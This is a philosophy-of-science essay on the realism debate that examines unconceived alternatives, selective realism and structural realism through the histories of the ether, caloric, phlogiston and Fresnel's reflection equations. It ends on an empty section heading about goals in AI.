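Kyle Stanford shifted the argument from theories to the people who devise them. In a book of 2006 he argued that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they could think of while failing to think of others that the evidence supported equally well. Later scientists then thought of one of these alternatives and accepted it. Stanford took many of his examples from nineteenth-century theories of inheritance. His "new induction" runs:

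1. In the past, scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their best theories.
2. Present scientists are probably no better at conceiving of all the alternatives.
3. Therefore there are probably serious alternatives to many present theories that nobody has conceived.

This argument avoids the problems with counting successful theories, and it supports Mill's worry about the ether with evidence from the history of science.

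The three failed entities fit his argument to different degrees. The ether fits best, since for most of the nineteenth century nobody had a theory of light waves without a medium. Caloric fits partly, because Lavoisier and Laplace knew the rival view that heat is motion, but nobody had yet conceived of the principles with which Clausius reconciled Joule and Carnot. Phlogiston fits only the earlier chemists, because from the 1780s its defenders knew Lavoisier's alternative and rejected it.

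Fahrbach has a useful way of locating the disagreement. He divides the step from a theory's success to its truth into three parts, so that the probability that a theory is true, given its success so far, is the product of

- the probability that it will go on succeeding, given its success so far;
- the probability that it fits everything anyone could observe, given that it goes on succeeding;
- the probability that it is true, given that it fits everything anyone could observe.

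If each of the three steps has a probability of 0.9, the result is about 0.73. Lorentz's final ether theory illustrates doubts about the third step, since it fits the same observations as Einstein's theory and at most one of the two is true. Fahrbach reads Stanford as mainly doubting the first step. On this reading, theories usually keep succeeding at the kinds of prediction they have already made, but fail when someone draws a new kind of prediction from them. For example, the wave theory with a stationary ether kept predicting interference fringes correctly, but failed when Michelson used it to predict an ether wind.

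Michael Devitt answers Stanford by arguing that scientists may have become better at finding alternatives, because methods for investigating unobserved things have improved and many more people now use them. However, having more scientists does little on its own to prevent them from overlooking alternatives if they all share the same assumption, as Maxwell's supporters and opponents did about waves. Mizrahi replies to Stanford that realists and their critics can both interpret his historical cases to suit themselves.

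The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more important answer, that unconceived alternatives threaten realism only if they differ radically from present theories. A future theory that keeps most of what chemists now believe about atoms would improve on their beliefs rather than refute them. The encyclopedia also recommends weighing the general record of science against the particular evidence for each theory. The agreement among Perrin's measurements makes it hard to imagine a successor theory without anything like atoms. But Hertz found it just as hard to imagine light without an ether, so realists need a way to tell which parts of a theory its successors are likely to keep.

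## Replies that keep the parts which did the work, 1982 to the present

Laudan's case relied on the claims that the central terms of theories such as Fresnel's referred to nothing, and that a theory with such terms could not be even approximately true. Realists first answered with looser accounts of reference, which allowed such terms to refer. When critics objected that these accounts let terms refer too easily, realists began to ask which parts of a false theory had produced its correct predictions.

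### Whether "ether" referred to something real

Hardin and Rosenberg (1982), in *In Defense of Convergent Realism*, offered realists two possible replies. The first was that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. For example, they held that nothing in modern biology matches a gene as Gregor Mendel conceived it, yet his laws of inheritance are close to the truth. The second was that a term refers to whatever plays the causal role its users had in mind. Physicists once used the ether to explain many of the things they now explain by the electromagnetic field, so on this view "ether" referred to the field all along.

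Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, answered that Hardin and Rosenberg's rule makes reference far too easy. Aristotle thought that a stone falls because it seeks its natural place, and Descartes thought that whirling matter drives it down. These ideas play much the same role in their theories as gravitational attraction does in Newton's. By that rule, Aristotle and Descartes were referring to gravitational attraction, although it had no place in either man's physics and they shared with Newton only the belief that something makes heavy bodies fall.

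Putnam's causal theory had the same weakness. If a term refers to whatever solves a certain problem, the fact that it refers is no evidence that its users understood the world. And if "ether" refers although nothing resembles the ether, realists can no longer infer from a theory's success that the things it describes exist.

In 1993 Philip Kitcher proposed a subtler account, in which the same word can refer on one occasion and fail to refer on another. Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to nothing when he meant air without the substance that burning bodies give off, because there is no such substance, but it referred to oxygen when he meant the gas that had made his breathing feel light and easy. This explains how Priestley could state truths about oxygen in the vocabulary of a false theory. But as Stanford (2003) objects in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, Priestley's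 words refer, on Kitcher's account, only on the occasions when their reference did not depend on phlogiston theory. The account therefore gives no reason to trust what present theories imply about unobserved things.

Stathis Psillos took a middle position in a 1999 book, arguing that a term refers only if something fits its "core causal description", meaning the properties a thing needs to play its part in the theory. "Phlogiston" does not refer, because no substance escapes from burning bodies in the way the theory required. In his view "ether" does refer, because the electromagnetic field carries light, and the ether did not have to be material to do that.

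Stanford replies that Maxwell, the leading ether theorist, thought the theory needed the ether. Maxwell ended his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* by arguing that energy in transit needs a medium, and quoted a remark that nothing can contain energy except "the inmost substance of material things". If Maxwell was wrong about which properties the ether needed, physicists today may be making the same mistake about the electromagnetic field.

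The survival of a name is a poor guide to continuity between theories. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what people would now say if physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether", and argues that dropping a word can hide a continuity and keeping one can hide a break. Chemists kept the word "oxygen", for example, but gave up much of what Lavoisier had believed about it. Chang (2011), in *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change*, uses oxygen and phlogiston to argue that scientists have often been careless about which entities they keep.

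### A test for the parts that did the work

Selective realists ask which of a theory's assumptions produced its successes, rather than defending the whole theory. Kitcher distinguished working posits, which play a real part in a theory's explanations, from presuppositional posits, which apparently have to exist if those explanations are true. He classed the ether as presuppositional because Fresnel calculated with waves and assumed that waves need a medium.

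Psillos gave a more explicit test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Suppose that scientists derive a prediction P from a hypothesis H, some other hypotheses H′, and auxiliary assumptions A, such as facts about the apparatus. With ⊢ standing for "together imply" and ⊬ for "do not imply", H contributes indispensably to the prediction if

1. H, H′, A ⊢ P;
2. H′, A ⊬ P;
3. there is no other available hypothesis H\*, consistent with H′ and A, such that H\*, H′, A ⊢ P.

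Psillos added that the replacement H\* must be independently motivated, able to explain something, and not ad hoc. Without these restrictions no hypothesis would pass, because anyone could write the prediction into H\* and derive it. Realists who adopt the test need to believe only the hypotheses that pass, so Laudan's list does not undermine their position if the false parts of each theory fail.

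### Whether heat had to be a substance

Psillos argued that the caloric theory's successful predictions did not depend on caloric being a material substance, because weaker assumptions were enough to produce them. Laplace's formula for the speed of sound supports him. It requires only that heat has no time to escape from a sound wave, and that air gives back the heat it absorbs in a slight expansion when it is compressed again. Physicists still accept the first assumption and regard the second as very nearly true, and neither implies that heat is a fluid.

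Carnot's theory is a harder case. His proof that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one did not need heat to be a fluid either, but it did need heat to be conserved, which is false. In 1824 nobody had proposed another premise to replace it, so if "available" means available at the time, the conservation of heat passes the test, and a realist of 1824 should have believed it. By 1851 Thomson had a replacement, his principle that no engine can produce work merely by cooling the coldest body around. Conservation therefore fails the test if "available" includes later discoveries, but nobody in 1824 could have known that.

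Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, so caloric still supports Laudan. This claim is most plausible for thermal expansion, which the theory explained by the repulsion between particles of caloric, but it was already a familiar fact that bodies expand when heated. Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, notes that it is unclear whether the successes Chang discusses include any novel predictions. For the speed of sound, which was a novel prediction, Psillos's argument is stronger.

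The two sides also disagree about how firmly the scientists believed that heat was material. Lavoisier's phrase "this substance, whatever it is" sounds cautious, but Stanford points out that in the same passage Lavoisier found it difficult to conceive of the phenomena without "a real, material substance". Some philosophers have concluded that historical evidence cannot settle the dispute. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that it can, because ordinary standards of historical accuracy are enough to judge the competing readings of Black and Lavoisier. Establishing what Lavoisier believed would still leave open what Laplace's derivation required.

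### Whether the bright spot needed a material ether

The bright spot behind a disc can be predicted without assuming that light is a vibration of a material ether. It is enough to assume that light is some kind of disturbance which spreads from every point it reaches, and whose contributions add or cancel according to the distance each has travelled. The ether's density and rigidity do not appear in the calculation. Even Lyons, who rejects selective realism, agrees that the ether's existence played no part in it.

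The density of the ether inside transparent bodies was dispensable in deriving Fresnel's formula for light in moving water, too. This case looks more troublesome because Fresnel himself derived the formula from that density, but it also follows from the wave theory together with Arago's finding that the Earth's motion does not change how a prism bends starlight.

Psillos accepts that the ether, as the carrier of light waves, played a crucial part in the theory's successes, so he needs the term "ether" to refer to something real. He holds that the ether was real but misdescribed. Kitcher defends the same theory by holding the opposite, that the ether contributed nothing to its successes. Kitcher's view fits the calculation of the bright spot better.

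### Lyons's objections and the amended test

Lyons argues that Psillos's third condition is irrelevant to assigning credit, because whether someone could have replaced H has no bearing on whether H led to the prediction. He also argues that the condition is too vague to apply. Psillos does not specify when the alternative has to be available or whether H′ and A must also pass the test, and he never applies the test step by step to the hypotheses he wants to keep. Lyons would drop the condition and credit every assumption that actually led scientists to a prediction, even a mystical belief or a mistaken calculation.

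In 1609 Johannes Kepler predicted that the Sun spins in the direction the planets travel, and faster than any of them goes round it. Many of the assumptions behind this prediction were false. He believed that planets move only when something pushes them, and that the Sun, which he thought divine, sweeps them along with rays. Within three years astronomers had seen sunspots move across the Sun's face and concluded that it spins.

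The discovery of Neptune, which realists like to cite, also depended on false assumptions. Lyons compares the planet that Leverrier and Adams described with the one that astronomers found:

| | Leverrier | Adams | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | 36.2 | 37.2 | 30.0 |
| Mass (Earth's = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |
| Eccentricity of the orbit (circle = 0) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |

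Yet Leverrier's predicted position was less than one degree out, and Adams's about two and a half.

Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, and Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, defend selective realism by changing the third condition. In their version, H deserves no belief if it contributes to a derivation only because it implies a weaker claim H\* that would have been enough. For example, "the passengers are 50 kilograms too heavy" implies "the passengers are too heavy", and an explanation may need only the weaker claim. This removes the question of when H\* has to be available, since anyone who holds H is already committed to H\*. Alai bases the requirement on Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than an explanation needs, and regards a no-miracles argument without this requirement as a straw man.

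The amended test works well for Neptune. To find the planet, astronomers needed only the claim that a body in roughly that direction was pulling on Uranus about as hard as Neptune does. A heavy planet far away can pull as hard as a lighter one nearby, so Leverrier's and Adams's false figures still implied roughly the right pull.

It also discusses Carnot, whose false assumption that heat is conserved implies Thomson's true principle that no engine can produce work merely by cooling the coldest body around. If heat can never be destroyed, no engine can turn it into work at all. Thomson's principle is enough to prove Carnot's result, but Carnot's mistaken conclusion about the specific heat of gases needed the full assumption.

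Kepler's reasoning contains no obvious weaker truth from which his prediction follows. The best reply is that the prediction's success doesn't need explaining, since a guess about which way the Sun turns has a fair chance of being right. Vickers makes the same point about Immanuel Velikovsky, who predicted in 1950 that the surface of Venus would be hot because the planet had recently been a comet thrown out by Jupiter. Venus is hot, but any temperature above about 50 degrees Celsius would have counted as a success. Vickers concludes that realists should let their confidence vary with how unlikely a correct prediction was, instead of treating all novel predictions alike.

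Vickers also distinguishes the assumptions in a derivation from beliefs that merely inspired it. In the 1750s lens makers built telescopes free of coloured fringes by combining two kinds of glass. They took the idea from the human eye, believing that its lens and the fluids around it cancelled the fringes. In fact the eye does not cancel them, and the brain removes them afterwards. The lenses worked because of how the two glasses bend light, and their design did not depend on the false belief about the eye.

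A theory of diffraction from the 1880s is a harder case for realists. Gustav Kirchhoff calculated the pattern that light forms after passing through a hole in a screen. He assumed that the light in the hole was the same as it would be without the screen. His predictions are extremely accurate, but modern computer calculations from Maxwell's equations show that the light in the hole is very different from what he assumed. Juha Saatsi and Vickers at first presented this as a false assumption that contributed to his accurate predictions.

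Vickers later decided that they had not proved it, because only part of the assumption may affect the pattern. The physicist Geoffrey Brooker had split Kirchhoff's assumed light into an infinite series of mathematical components, some of which fade too quickly to reach a distant point. Vickers leaves the case open, but he doubts that these components were part of what Kirchhoff believed. If a car weighs K/3, one can also write its weight as K/2 − K/4 + K/8 − K/16 and so on, but no part of the car has negative weight.

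Others have offered counterexamples to the amended test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Florian Boge's cases from nuclear physics and psychological measurement, and Dana Tulodziecki's from the nineteenth-century theory that miasma, or foul air, causes disease. It also reports Dean Peters's complaint that the test leaves out how theories unify different facts. Vickers himself also worried that the weakest sufficient claim may turn out to be no more than the theory's mathematics, but Alai denies that this follows.

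### The charge of hindsight

In his 2006 book, Stanford argued that selective realists use present theories both to decide which parts of an old theory were true and to decide which parts produced its successes. Agreement between the two judgments is then "virtually guaranteed", so it is no evidence for realism. The analysis of Carnot above is open to this objection, since it relied on Thomson's principle to pick out the useful part of the conservation of heat.

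Psillos replied that these are separate questions, and that one can answer the question about success without knowing what came later. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives the example of Mercury's orbit, which slowly turns. Newton's theory explained 531 seconds of arc of this turning per century by the pull of the other planets. Einstein accepted that success and credited it to Newton's law of attraction. He therefore required his own theory of gravity to reproduce the law as a limiting case, and then used it to explain the part that Newton's theory could not.

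Psillos is right that one can examine a derivation without knowing which theory will replace it. Anyone in 1818 could have checked that Fresnel's sum did not include the density of the ether. But Mercury is an easy example, because astronomers used the law of attraction itself in their calculations. Even if scientists keep the parts that produced a theory's successes, it does not follow that those parts are true, as Chang and Stanford both argue. Psillos answers that truth best explains why those parts keep surviving and producing successes. This is another inference to the best explanation, so it faces the same charge of circularity as the no-miracles argument.

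### Whether anyone could find the idle parts at the time

Selective realism helps with present theories only if scientists can identify the idle parts before a new theory exposes them. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so, and that these failures support a new pessimistic induction about scientists' ability to identify idle parts, rather than about theories. Maxwell, for example, insisted on a material medium, and Lavoisier on a fluid of heat. In 1892 the German biologist August Weismann called it "inevitable" that cells of different kinds contain different hereditary material, because otherwise they could not have different properties. Biologists now think that nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but that different kinds of cell use different ones.

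Scientists were better at recognising which details were doubtful. Carnot, Fizeau and Maxwell all expressed reservations about parts of the theories they used. But Maxwell expressed no such reservations about the existence of the ether, which later physicists stopped believing in.

Vickers proposes starting from an impressive novel prediction with an uncontroversial derivation and working backwards one step at a time, keeping only what each step strictly needs. What remains at the end deserves belief. He admits that this method does not yet work, because a weaker claim is always enough. If a derivation uses H, it will also work with "things behave as if H were true", which leaves a realist with very little to believe. It is also unclear how much of a theory's interpretation a derivation strictly needs.

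A more modest version looks only for assumptions that can be removed. Kirchhoff could have checked which of his assumptions about the light in the hole affected the pattern. He could then have predicted that later physicists would abandon any that did not, and they could have tested his prediction. Fresnel's contemporaries could have found in the same way that the bright spot was not evidence for a material ether.

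For present theories, the method is therefore better at showing where belief lacks support than at showing what to believe. A physicist can trace how a theory produced a successful prediction and find assumptions that played no part. The assumptions that did play a part may still include something false that nobody yet knows how to remove, as those in Carnot's proof included the conservation of heat. Checking Fresnel's derivation would have shown Maxwell that the bright spot did not support his belief in the medium, but not that the belief was false. He might still have held it, because it also rested on his argument about energy.

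## Structural realism and what survives a change of theory, from Poincaré to the present

Physicists still use equations that Fresnel derived from a vibrating ether, although they no longer believe in the ether. In 1989 the British philosopher John Worrall used the survival of such equations to support a position he called structural realism. He thought the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction were both strong, and he wanted to respect both. Structural realism holds that the equations of successful theories correctly describe the relations among unobserved things, but that nobody should trust what the theories imply about the nature of those things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Worrall as saying of the change from Fresnel's optics to Maxwell's that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content".

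Worrall found the idea in Poincaré's contribution to the "bankruptcy of science" debate. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Poincaré pointed out that Fresnel's equations remained true after Maxwell because they express relations that had not changed. Only the name for the things related had changed, from motion to electric current. He thought people could know such relations but not the things themselves.

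Duhem is a less certain forerunner of structural realism. He believed that a good physical theory gradually approaches a "natural classification", an ordering of laws that reflects a real order in the world. Worrall and others therefore count him as a kind of structural realist, but according to the encyclopedia, some of his writing fits instrumentalism better.

Votsis (2011), in *Structural Realism*, reconstructs the historical argument for the position. With his later amendment to the first premise, it runs:

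1. Scientists keep all the structural parts of a theory that produced its successes, and only those parts.
2. If a part survives, it is approximately true.
3. If a part does not survive, it is false.
4. Therefore the structural parts that produced the successes are approximately true, and the rest is false.

The amendment deals with Kyle Stanford's example of an abandoned structural claim, Weismann's claim about hereditary material. Votsis replies that this claim never produced a genuine predictive success, so premise 1 does not apply to it.

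### Fresnel's equations by two routes

When light falls on glass, some of it bounces off. Fresnel worked out how much in the early 1820s, treating two directions of vibration separately. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *r* the same angle for the ray inside the glass. If the incoming wave has an amplitude, or size of vibration, of 1, the reflected wave has amplitude

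a = −sin(i − r)/sin(i + r)

when the light vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, and

a = −tan(i − r)/tan(i + r)

when it vibrates within that plane. The brightness of the light is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

In modern notation, Fresnel's derivation goes as follows, where *b* is the amplitude of the wave that enters the glass and *n* is the refractive index of the glass:

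1. The ether is equally rigid in air and glass but n² times as dense in glass, which makes light n times slower there.
2. The energy reaching the surface each second equals the energy leaving it. A wave delivers energy in proportion to the ether's density, the wave's speed and the square of its amplitude, so (1 − a²) cos i = nb² cos r.
3. The ether does not slip along the surface, so its movement along the surface is the same on both sides. For vibrations at right angles to the plane of the rays, 1 + a = b. For vibrations within the plane, only part of the movement is along the surface, and (1 + a) cos i = b cos r.
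4. Dividing the energy equation by the no-slip equation gives (1 − a) cos i = nb cos r in the first case and 1 − a = nb in the second.
5. Eliminating b, and using the law of refraction, sin i = n sin r, gives the two formulas.

Maxwell's theory has no moving ether in the calculation. Light consists of an electric and a magnetic field at right angles to each other and to the ray:

1. For a given electric field, the magnetic field is n times as strong in glass as in air.
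2. The part of each field that lies along the surface must be the same on both sides. Saatsi (2005), in *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, explains why for the electric field. Imagine a thin rectangular loop with one long side in the air and the other in the glass. By Faraday's law, the electric field around the loop depends on the changing magnetism passing through it. As the loop gets thinner, this shrinks to nothing, so the field along the two long sides must match.
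3. For an electric field at right angles to the plane of the rays, matching the electric fields gives 1 + a = b, and matching the magnetic fields gives (1 − a) cos i = nb cos r.
4. For an electric field within the plane, the two conditions are (1 + a) cos i = b cos r and 1 − a = nb.

These are the same equations as in steps 3 and 4 of Fresnel's derivation, so they have the same solutions. Hendrik Lorentz was the first to derive the formulas from Maxwell's theory, in his 1875 doctoral thesis.

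For light falling straight onto the glass, both angles shrink to zero. For very small angles the sine is equal to the angle itself, and i = nr, so the first formula becomes

a = −(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Ordinary glass has a refractive index of about 1.5, which makes a equal to −0.2. Each surface of a window pane therefore reflects 0.2², or 4 per cent, of the light, and the two together reflect about 8 per cent. These figures are the same whether light is a movement of the ether or an electromagnetic wave.

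The formulas also explained why light reflected at one angle, about 56 degrees for glass, is all polarised in the same direction, which had baffled Thomas Young. At that angle i + r is 90 degrees, whose tangent is infinite, so the second formula gives zero. Whewell reports that Arago's measurements confirmed Fresnel's results, and he considered the explanation of this angle striking evidence that the results had some real foundation.

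Fresnel once relied on his equations without a clear picture of what the ether was doing. Light inside glass is entirely reflected if it meets the surface at more than about 42 degrees from the perpendicular. The law of refraction then requires a sine greater than 1, and his formulas give complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Fresnel guessed that these numbers described how far the reflection shifts the wave's crests. He calculated the angles at which repeated reflections would turn ordinary polarised light into light whose vibration goes round in a circle, and experiments confirmed the result.

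Fresnel's equations describe the electric field in Maxwell's theory better than they described the elastic ether he pictured. According to Whewell, Fresnel solved the first case by treating the ether like colliding elastic bodies, but for the second, in which the vibrations lie within the plane of the rays, he needed an extra assumption about movement parallel to the surface. He imposed no condition on movement towards or away from the surface, and his solution implies that the ether just above the glass moves up and down n² times as far as the ether just below it, or 2.25 times for ordinary glass. A continuous solid could not do this without tearing or overlapping. An electric field can change abruptly at a surface, and in Maxwell's theory it jumps by exactly this factor because electric charge builds up on the surface of the glass.

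Poincaré and Worrall presented the move from Fresnel to Maxwell as a change from an ether to a field. Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, calls the version of this history told in debates about realism badly distorted, because Maxwell and his followers kept the ether until 1905. They mainly changed the account of what happened in it. Fresnel's equations did survive the loss of the ether itself, but showing this requires following them past Einstein. Wright adds that they hold only in particular circumstances. Intense laser light, for example, can alter the optical properties of the glass it enters, so a fixed refractive index is an approximation.

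### Equations that survive only as limits

Few old equations survive a change of theory as neatly as Fresnel's. Most can be recovered from the new theory only under special conditions, as Newton's formula for momentum follows from Einstein's when bodies move slowly. Worrall therefore appealed to the correspondence principle, which the philosopher Heinz Post stated in 1971. It requires a new theory to reduce to the old one under the conditions in which experiments had confirmed the old one well. Worrall argued that the principle applies only to the mathematics, so it supports structural realism rather than realism about the things the equations describe.

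It is not obvious, however, that a structure recovered in this way has survived. In special relativity, a moving observer's time is

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²).

If c were infinite, this would become t′ = t, which expresses Newton's view that everyone shares the same time. But for any finite c, however large, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen together, so universal time appears only at the limit. The philosopher of physics Michael Redhead called such a change discontinuous and compared it to turning a circle into a straight line, which has ends and encloses nothing.

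Votsis replies that discontinuity comes in degrees. Turning a circle into an oval destroys its centre, but the oval is still a closed curve. Similarly, Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about simultaneity, but in both, a body that moves uniformly for one observer moves uniformly for the other. Votsis would count a structure as preserved if it keeps some of its essential features. He argues that two random structures would be very unlikely to share such features.

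That argument is weaker than it looks, because scientists don't pick new theories at random. Einstein required his theory of gravity to reproduce Newton's, so the resemblance between them needs no further explanation. According to Stemeroff (2022), retained structure must mean that successive theories represent the same reality in some sense, since otherwise it could be what Psillos calls "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Psillos's alternative is hard to rule out by looking only at which equations survive. It explains the survival of Fresnel's equations less well, because Maxwell did not build his theory to fit the reflection of light.

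The principle concerns only what new theories keep from old ones. Einstein's E = mc² has no counterpart in Newton's mechanics, but that is no objection, since a better theory should contain something new. It would matter more if a new theory lost something the old one had. Descartes used whirling matter that carried the planets to explain why they lie in nearly the same plane and circle the Sun in the same direction. Newton's law of gravity explained neither fact. Votsis notes that the historian Thomas Kuhn drew attention to losses like this, and that Post denied that scientists ever lose a well-confirmed part of a theory. This example is consistent with Post's claim, because Descartes's followers had used the whirling matter to explain known facts about the planets but had not confirmed it.

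### Caloric and phlogiston as tests

The caloric theory offers structural realists some good examples. Laplace's formula for the speed of sound survived unchanged, and Votsis cites Carnot's result about the greatest possible efficiency as another structure that outlived caloric. For a perfect engine that takes in heat Q_h at temperature T_h and gives out Q_c at T_c, Carnot's equation was

Q_h = Q_c,

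and Clausius's was

Q_h/T_h = Q_c/T_c.

Carnot was right that an engine conserves some quantity, though he had the wrong one.

But Q_h = Q_c is itself an equation, and Carnot used it to derive his result. The modern equation is Q_h = Q_c + W, where W is the work done, so Carnot's holds only when W is zero. W is zero in an ice calorimeter, where experiments had confirmed the conservation of heat, but not in an engine. Worrall can therefore say that the conservation of heat survived as a limit. But Carnot used it where it does not hold and had no way of knowing its limits, so believing only the theory's equations would not have protected him from his error about the specific heat of gases.

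Phlogiston is a harder test, because the theory had almost no equations. In 2011 the philosopher James Ladyman argued that it had a structure all the same, in the way it grouped chemical changes:

| Process | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| Burning charcoal | Charcoal loses phlogiston | Charcoal combines with oxygen |
| Turning a metal to calx | Metal loses phlogiston | Metal combines with oxygen |
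| Breathing | Animal gives off phlogiston | Animal uses up oxygen |
| Smelting with charcoal | Calx gains phlogiston from charcoal | Calx loses oxygen to charcoal |

Both theories treat the first three processes as the same kind of change and smelting as the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that chemists can reinterpret the phlogistonists' affinity tables, which listed how strongly substances tend to combine, in Lavoisier's terms.

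Ladyman is right about the grouping, which was a real discovery. But it's less clear that it revealed anything unobserved, since chemists could see the changes. The theory went beyond these observations by positing a substance that moved from the charcoal to the calx, when in fact oxygen moves from the calx to the charcoal. Anyone who calls this continuity of structure has to leave the direction of movement out of the structure.

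### Ramsey sentences and Newman's objection

These cases raise the question of what exactly counts as structure. Many structural realists have used a device that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey invented in the 1920s. To write a theory's Ramsey sentence, one replaces each term for an unobserved thing with "something". Take a very small theory of phlogiston:

1. Everything that burns contains phlogiston.
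2. Everything that contains phlogiston can turn a calx into metal.

The theory's Ramsey sentence is "There is some property X such that everything that burns has X, and everything that has X can turn a calx into metal." The terms for burning, calx and metal remain, because people can observe these things. Every conclusion about burning and metals that followed from the original theory still follows. The sentence appears to mean that some unspecified hidden property stands in these relations, which is just what a structural realist wants to believe.

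The mathematician Max Newman had already found the flaw in this approach in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of objects has every structure that its number of members allows. Suppose someone claims that three pebbles stand in a relation that holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but not from the first to the third. In mathematics a relation is just a list of ordered pairs, and one can always write the list "first and second, second and third", so the claim is true of any three pebbles. We learn from it only that there are enough pebbles. Russell admitted that Newman was right.

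The same thing happens with the sentence about phlogiston. If everything that burns can turn a calx into metal, then X can be the property of burning. The Ramsey sentence is true but contains no information about anything hidden. In 2004 the philosopher Jeffrey Ketland proved a general version of this result, which is roughly that a Ramsey sentence is true if the theory fits everything observable and the world contains the right number of unobserved things. A structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence therefore believes little more than van Fraassen does.

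Worrall and Elie Zahar replied that the sentence is far from empty, since it keeps the observational terms and so makes predictions that can fail. This is true, but it shows only that the sentence has some content, and realists also wanted it to have content about unobserved things.

Another reply is to replace fewer terms. If "gives off" stays, the sentence might read: "There is something that burning charcoal gives off, that puts out flames when the air is full of it, and that plants remove." This something must really leave the charcoal, which rules out the property of burning. But the sentence is true of carbon dioxide, which is not what Stahl had in mind. If we add that metals give off the same thing when they turn to calx, carbon dioxide no longer fits and the sentence is false, as it should be. Saatsi concludes that whether the method gives an interesting account of structure depends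 on which terms one removes and on the logic one uses. Keeping more terms also makes structural realism less distinctive, because each term kept is a claim about what the hidden thing does.

A third reply restricts X to real properties or relations, which affect how things behave, and excludes arbitrary lists. Joseph Melia and Saatsi examined proposals like this in 2006, along with versions that require the relations to hold as a matter of law. Such restrictions can block Newman's trick. However, a structural realist then needs a reason to believe that a real property is involved, and that belief is already partly about the nature of things.

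### Whether structure can be separated from nature

Psillos objects that the structure of a thing cannot be clearly separated from its nature. Physicists explain what mass is by stating laws about how it resists acceleration and gives rise to gravity, and they do not add a separate account of its nature. If the laws already describe what a thing is like, someone who knows the laws knows something about its nature, and structural realism no longer differs from ordinary scientific realism.

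This objection may go too far, since a person can know a good deal about how a thing behaves without knowing what it is. Black measured latent heat accurately while mistaken about what heat was. But Psillos is right that we learn very little from equations alone. If a rope is tied to another that is 2.25 times as heavy per metre, the knot reflects 4 per cent of a pulse's energy. The same formula applies to light striking glass, yet nobody would conclude that the rope and the light have anything deep in common.

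Saatsi finds that Worrall uses "structure" in two senses. Sometimes Worrall means the mathematical form of the equations. Elsewhere he credits Fresnel with discovering that light depends on something oscillating at right angles to the ray, which is a property that ropes, elastic solids and electric fields can all have, rather than a fact about mathematics. Saatsi argues that properties of this kind explain Fresnel's success. Fresnel attributed them to the wrong thing, but his derivation used only the properties. Saatsi therefore rejects Psillos's claim that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, and denies that realists need to limit their claims to mathematical structure.

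This is the most convincing account of the reflection equations. It explains why two derivations from such different pictures contain the same pairs of equations, and identifies what Fresnel got right more precisely than "the ether" or "the structure" does. It is less useful as general advice, because it takes a detailed study to find the properties each success depended on.

Van Fraassen accepts that structure survives but does not draw a realist conclusion. In his empiricist version of structuralism, theories represent the structure of observable phenomena, and scientists reject a new theory that loses its predecessor's successful predictions. Fresnel's equations fit this view well, because anyone with a lamp, a piece of glass and a light meter can check that 4 per cent of the light comes back. A realist has to identify something unobservable that also survived, and the best candidate is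 again the sideways vibration.

### Structure without objects

Worrall's position concerns what people can know, and it allows that unobserved objects have hidden natures. In 1998 Ladyman proposed a more radical view, ontic structural realism, which Steven French has also developed at length. On this view the world fundamentally consists of structure, with nothing hidden behind it. Votsis distinguishes three versions. In the first there are no objects, in the second objects exist but are not individuals, and in the third individuals exist but have no natures apart from their relations. Philosophers often attribute the first version to Ladyman, but he told Votsis that he had never meant to deny that objects exist.

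The main support comes from quantum physics. Two ordinary balls can be placed in two boxes in four ways: both in the left, both in the right, or one in each, with either ball on the left. For two photons, physicists count only three arrangements, because exchanging the photons makes no difference. If all the arrangements are equally likely, the chance of finding both in the same box is a half for the balls and two thirds for the photons. This seems to suggest that there is no fact about which photon is which.

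One can also keep the photons as individuals and suppose that the laws forbid some of the arrangements. Both descriptions fit the physics. Ontic structural realists recommend believing only in the structure that the two share. Critics answer that a relation requires things to relate, just as a marriage requires spouses. The version that keeps objects but gives them no nature beyond their relations avoids this difficulty, but it is much closer to views that ordinary realists could accept.

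Ontic structural realism does little to answer Laudan, whatever its merits in quantum physics. A historian still has to find out which parts of the theories of ether and caloric survived, and would find the same parts whether or not the world contains anything besides structure. Saatsi judges both the ontic version and the one based on Ramsey sentences to be incomplete answers to the argument from history.

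### Finding the survivors in advance

Some philosophers of physics have recently tried to identify the durable parts of a theory before its successor arrives. Physicists expect their present theories of particles to fail at some very high energy, Λ. They can calculate how much unknown processes at that energy would affect experiments at a lower energy, E. Part of the effect is to change a few numbers that experimenters measure anyway. In many cases the rest is of the order of (E/Λ)², which is about one part in a million if E is a thousandth of Λ. In 2019 Porter Williams argued that realists can use such calculations to pick out the claims that do not depend on the unknown details, and believe those.

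This is an advance on judging theories with hindsight. But Laura Ruetsche has objected that the calculations cover only successors that are themselves quantum field theories. They show nothing about a kind of successor that nobody has conceived. A physicist in 1840 could have compared the ether theories of Fresnel, Green and MacCullagh to see which claims they shared. He would have found that all three included both the ether and the sideways vibration of light, and physicists still accept only the vibration.

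## Goals and utility functions as theoretical entities in AI, up to 2026

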